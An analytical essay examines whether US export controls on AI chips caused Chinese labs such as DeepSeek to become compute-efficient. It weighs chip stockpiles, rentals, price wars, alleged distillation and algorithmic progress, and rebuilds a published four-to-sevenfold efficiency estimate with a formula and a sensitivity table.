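Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for statistical signs that the controls had affected AI research. They first counted "forks", the copies that developers make of public code on GitHub, in the weeks around four US policy events: the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which supports the American chip industry. Around these events, weekly forks of code related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers whom the team associated with China, compared with 0.012 among those it associated with the United States.

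The team assigned forks to countries by time of day, counting those made up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use universal time, in which hour 17 is around midday in New York and early evening in Berlin. If the team used those times unchanged, its Chinese group includes most of the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rules, and a popular new model leads people to copy code with or without new export rules.

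Jin and colleagues also counted AI papers on methods that save compute, memory or money, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "quantization", "low-rank adaptation" and "GPU-hours". They found that China's output on these subjects rose relative to America's after the 2022 controls. But they measured the difference between the two countries' counts, not the share of each country's AI papers that were about efficiency, so the difference could widen just because China's total output grew faster. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 100 of them about efficiency. If China's total doubles and America's grows by a fifth, with efficiency still a tenth of both, China will publish 200 efficiency papers to America's 120. The same study reports that China's AI output did grow quickly in these years.

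The counting method has two other problems. It counts each author of a paper separately, so larger teams raise the total. The search terms also include "IoT device" and "microcontroller", which match work on small devices that has little to do with a shortage of training chips.

The team claims only an association between the controls and these changes, and did not measure how much compute any model needed. It also cites a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei as evidence that restrictions led Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own. That also differs from efficiency, since a company can switch to Chinese chips and use them wastefully.

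### Were DeepSeek's chips really so scarce?

DeepSeek had access to more compute than most Chinese labs. By mid-2022, only four other companies in China had as many A100s as High-Flyer, its parent company, according to CSIS. The World Economic Forum says that High-Flyer and others stockpiled these chips because they expected the controls. Liang Wenfeng said instead that High-Flyer had always wanted to run larger experiments. RAND suggests that access to High-Flyer's cluster may explain DeepSeek's efficiency. That would almost reverse the argument from scarcity, because DeepSeek would have found ways to save compute by having enough chips to look for them.

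DeepSeek may have had many more chips. SemiAnalysis, which CSIS cites, estimated in early 2025 that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, as well as the A100s. Allowing for the H20's lower speed, the newer chips would equal about 24,500 H100s, twelve times the cluster that trained V3. The estimate relies on anonymous sources and fits badly with the leaked minutes of July 2026, which put DeepSeek's fleet at about 20,000 chips, most of them recently delivered. But DeepSeek would have had a reason not to mention any H100s, since Nvidia could never legally sell them in China.

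If DeepSeek had hidden chips, it could have done more research before V3's final run, and less of its success could be credited to working under a shortage. The number of GPU-hours the final run took would be the same.

Renting reduced the shortage for other labs. Even Brookings noted that restricted companies could use chips elsewhere in the world and that a black market existed. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that the United States would have six times the compute available to Chinese companies in 2027. Strictly enforcing limits on remote access and smuggling, and ending H200 licences, would raise that to twelve times. On these figures, about half of the compute available to Chinese companies depends on channels that Washington could still close. Leaving those channels out understates how much compute Chinese labs had and so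 overstates their efficiency.

### Traders, investors and price wars

High-Flyer had its own reasons to care about efficiency. Part of the hedge fund's business was high-frequency trading, in which companies spend heavily on making their computers faster so they can act on news a few billionths of a second before competitors. American AI labs told CSIS that they, too, recruit engineers from that industry. Even without export controls, DeepSeek would probably have had people skilled at getting more out of chips.

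Money is another constraint. Testimony that Brookings published in April 2026 blames the shortage of compute at Chinese labs on both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The difference is greater for startups. Chinese AI startups raised $12.4 billion in 2025 and American ones $285 billion, 23 times as much, according to Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic's *Inside the Chinese AI labs where America's AI controls created its toughest competition* (2026), a report on a week of visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies. Most Chinese startups couldn't have matched American spending on chips even without the controls. DeepSeek was an exception, if Liang was right that money had never been its problem.

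Chinese labs also compete fiercely with each other. Azhar and Petrovic found that beating a competitor in Shanghai or Hangzhou could matter more to these labs than catching up with labs in San Francisco. In June 2026, War on the Rocks, an American security policy publication, described how price wars were destroying profit margins across the industry, a pattern that Chinese commentators call involution (内卷). A lab in a price war has to cut its costs no matter how many chips it can buy.

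A company can sell at a loss to win customers, so low prices don't prove low costs. DeepSeek charged an eleventh as much for V4-Pro input as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6 input, and a twenty-eighth as much for output. But Zhipu claims a gross margin of 50% on GLM-5, and Azhar and Petrovic put MiniMax's margin on business customers at 70%. If those figures are right, at least some of the low prices reflect lower costs.

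### Published research and copied answers

Much of what made Chinese models efficient began in the United States. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and Moonshot built its training method on Keller Jordan's Muon. Labs that follow also benefit from knowing that a goal is reachable. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched after the first runner broke it. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch doubts that such effects are large enough to close the gap between labs. A Chinese lab with unlimited chips would have had these advantages too.

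Distillation is a more controversial way to save compute. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of buying American AI subscriptions in bulk and training on the answers. Osmonbekov reports that the agencies said the companies had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024, and that this had let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

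If the accusations are true, they could explain part of the apparent efficiency, because the Chinese company counts only the cost of training the student model, not what the American company paid to train the teacher model. DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a smaller model can gain from training on R1's answers.

But distillation can't explain the savings that come from a model's design. V3's mixture of experts and latent attention work the same way whatever text DeepSeek trained it on, and anyone can check both in the published model. Distillation also wouldn't reduce the hours of V3's main training run, which account for nearly all of its reported cost. If DeepSeek did use distillation, some of V3's ability came from computing that the reported cost leaves out.

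The size of this effect is unknown. Estimating it would require knowing how many answers from American models each company used and how its own model would have performed without them. Distillation may also be partly a result of the controls, since a lab with few chips has more reason to use answers produced on someone else's. In that case, the controls encouraged Chinese labs to save compute by copying rather than by inventing better methods.

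### Efficiency without an embargo

American labs have also become much more efficient, even though they can buy Nvidia's best chips. RAND reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months over twelve years, a total reduction of about 262,000 times. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms raise efficiency threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. CSIS concludes that DeepSeek's advances fitted the existing trend and were surprising because they came from China.

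Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now chief science officer of the American lab Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of these advanced the frontier. That limit is only about ten times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic favours tighter export controls, so it has an interest in stressing compute, but his remarks about algorithms don't obviously serve that interest.

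Azhar and Petrovic note that researchers at American labs also complain about a shortage of chips, and that Microsoft and Anthropic have said the shortage cost them revenue. Nearly every lab has a reason to use chips efficiently, because it has too few for everything promising it could do with them.

American and Chinese labs use the savings differently. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that gains in cost efficiency "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". An American gain therefore produces a better model, while a Chinese gain of the same size may produce a cheap one, which makes the efficiency easier to recognise. CSIS also reports that some of DeepSeek's innovations were already in use at American companies that had not published them.

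One comparison does support the argument from scarcity. V3 took about a tenth as many operations per token to train as Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, and did better overall in DeepSeek's tests. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three to six each year, five months would account for a factor of only 1.6 to 2.1. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and used them less carefully, as Brookings would predict. But Meta chose a dense model when other labs were already using mixtures of experts, so it doesn't represent American labs well.

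The American gains don't disprove the claim about scarcity, since the controls might have made Chinese labs improve even faster. But anyone making the claim has to show that Chinese labs improved faster, not just that they improved. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in compute efficiency.

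### Four to seven times as much from each chip?

Azhar and Petrovic estimated in May 2026 that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as the scaling laws predict. Their article, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本*, compares these labs to Toyota, which learned to build better cars at lower cost when steel was expensive and capital was scarce.

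Azhar and Petrovic start from the compute available in each country. The United States had three times as much as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. China's total at the end of 2025 was roughly what the United States had two years earlier. Azhar and Petrovic assume that half of the Chinese compute went to inference, which leaves about as much for training as American labs had in mid-2023. With the same methods, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. DeepSeek put the actual gap at three to six months, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put it at eight months. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the difference to efficiency.

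These assumptions are enough to rebuild an estimate, though their own steps may have been different. If China had an eighth of America's compute and was two years behind, American compute grew eightfold in 24 months, so it doubled every eight months. Eight months before the end of 2025, the United States had half as much compute as at the end of the year, or four times as much as China had by then. If the two countries use the same share for training, a Chinese lab that matches an American model from eight months earlier has done so with a quarter of the compute. In general,

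efficiency factor = G × (s_US / s_CN) / 2^(m/8),

where G is the gap in compute, s_US and s_CN are the shares used for training, and m is the lag in months. An eightfold gap, a lag of eight months and equal shares give 8/2 = 4. If the lag is six months and American labs use three quarters of their compute for training while Chinese labs use half, the result is 12/1.68, or about 7. The formula thus reproduces the published range.

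The result changes a great deal with other reasonable assumptions:

| Assumptions | Factor if the lag is 8 months | Factor if the lag is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Eightfold gap, equal shares for training | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Eightfold gap, three quarters for training in the US, half in China | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 5.7-fold gap, equal shares | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Eightfold gap, equal shares, methods improve threefold a year | 1.9 | 2.7 |
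| Eightfold gap, equal shares, methods improve sixfold a year | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 5.7-fold gap, equal shares, methods improve sixfold a year | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The 5.7-fold gap comes from comparing ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes smuggled and rented chips, with the roughly 16 million in the United States. If Chinese labs had more compute than Azhar and Petrovic assumed, they needed less efficiency to reach their current level.

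The share of compute used for training is just as uncertain. Azhar and Petrovic assume a high share for inference partly because they estimate that China was generating about 9,000 trillion tokens a month in February 2026, or 300 trillion a day. Their Chinese translators point out that the National Data Administration put the figure for March at over 140 trillion a day. If inference took a quarter of China's compute instead of half, the labs had 50% more for training, and the efficiency factor falls by a third.

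Copied methods make the largest difference. The calculation assumes that a given amount of training compute always produces the same ability, but a lab that matches an American model eight months later can use everything the field has learned since. That alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.1 if methods improve threefold a year, or 3.3 if they improve sixfold. Dividing by these factors removes most of the apparent advantage. In the last row, which uses a lag of eight months, Chinese labs come out slightly less efficient than American labs of the same date.

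Other considerations could raise or lower the factor. China divides its compute among more labs than the United States does, so the gap between individual labs may be wider than the national one. If a Chinese lab has a twentieth of its rival's compute and is eight months behind, the factor is 10, or between 3 and 5 after allowing for better methods. But a country can also concentrate its chips on one model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still build one flagship product, though it can't make many or develop a wide range. A small lag for the best Chinese model therefore doesn't require unusual efficiency nationwide. Distillation would lower the factor further.

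Even a large efficiency factor wouldn't show that the export controls caused the efficiency. Azhar and Petrovic start their explanation of the labs' efficiency with the fierce competition between them and the speed at which published methods spread, both of which would exist without an embargo. Toyota is also a better example of the effects of a money shortage than of an export ban.

### A more severe shortage

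The US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres could provide a better test, because it takes compute away from labs that had come to depend on it. If scarcity causes efficiency, those labs should now become more efficient at a faster rate than before. The severity of the shortage will depend partly on Chinese chipmakers. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium Group expects the compute gap to reach 17 times by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly.

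The results will be hard to interpret because American companies are restricting distillation at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both measures as a clampdown on tactics that Chinese labs have long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. If the lag grows that long, it could be because the labs have fewer chips or fewer answers from American models to train on. Researchers could begin to separate these causes by comparing labs that lost more overseas compute with labs that lost little, provided the labs keep publishing how many parameters and tokens their models use.
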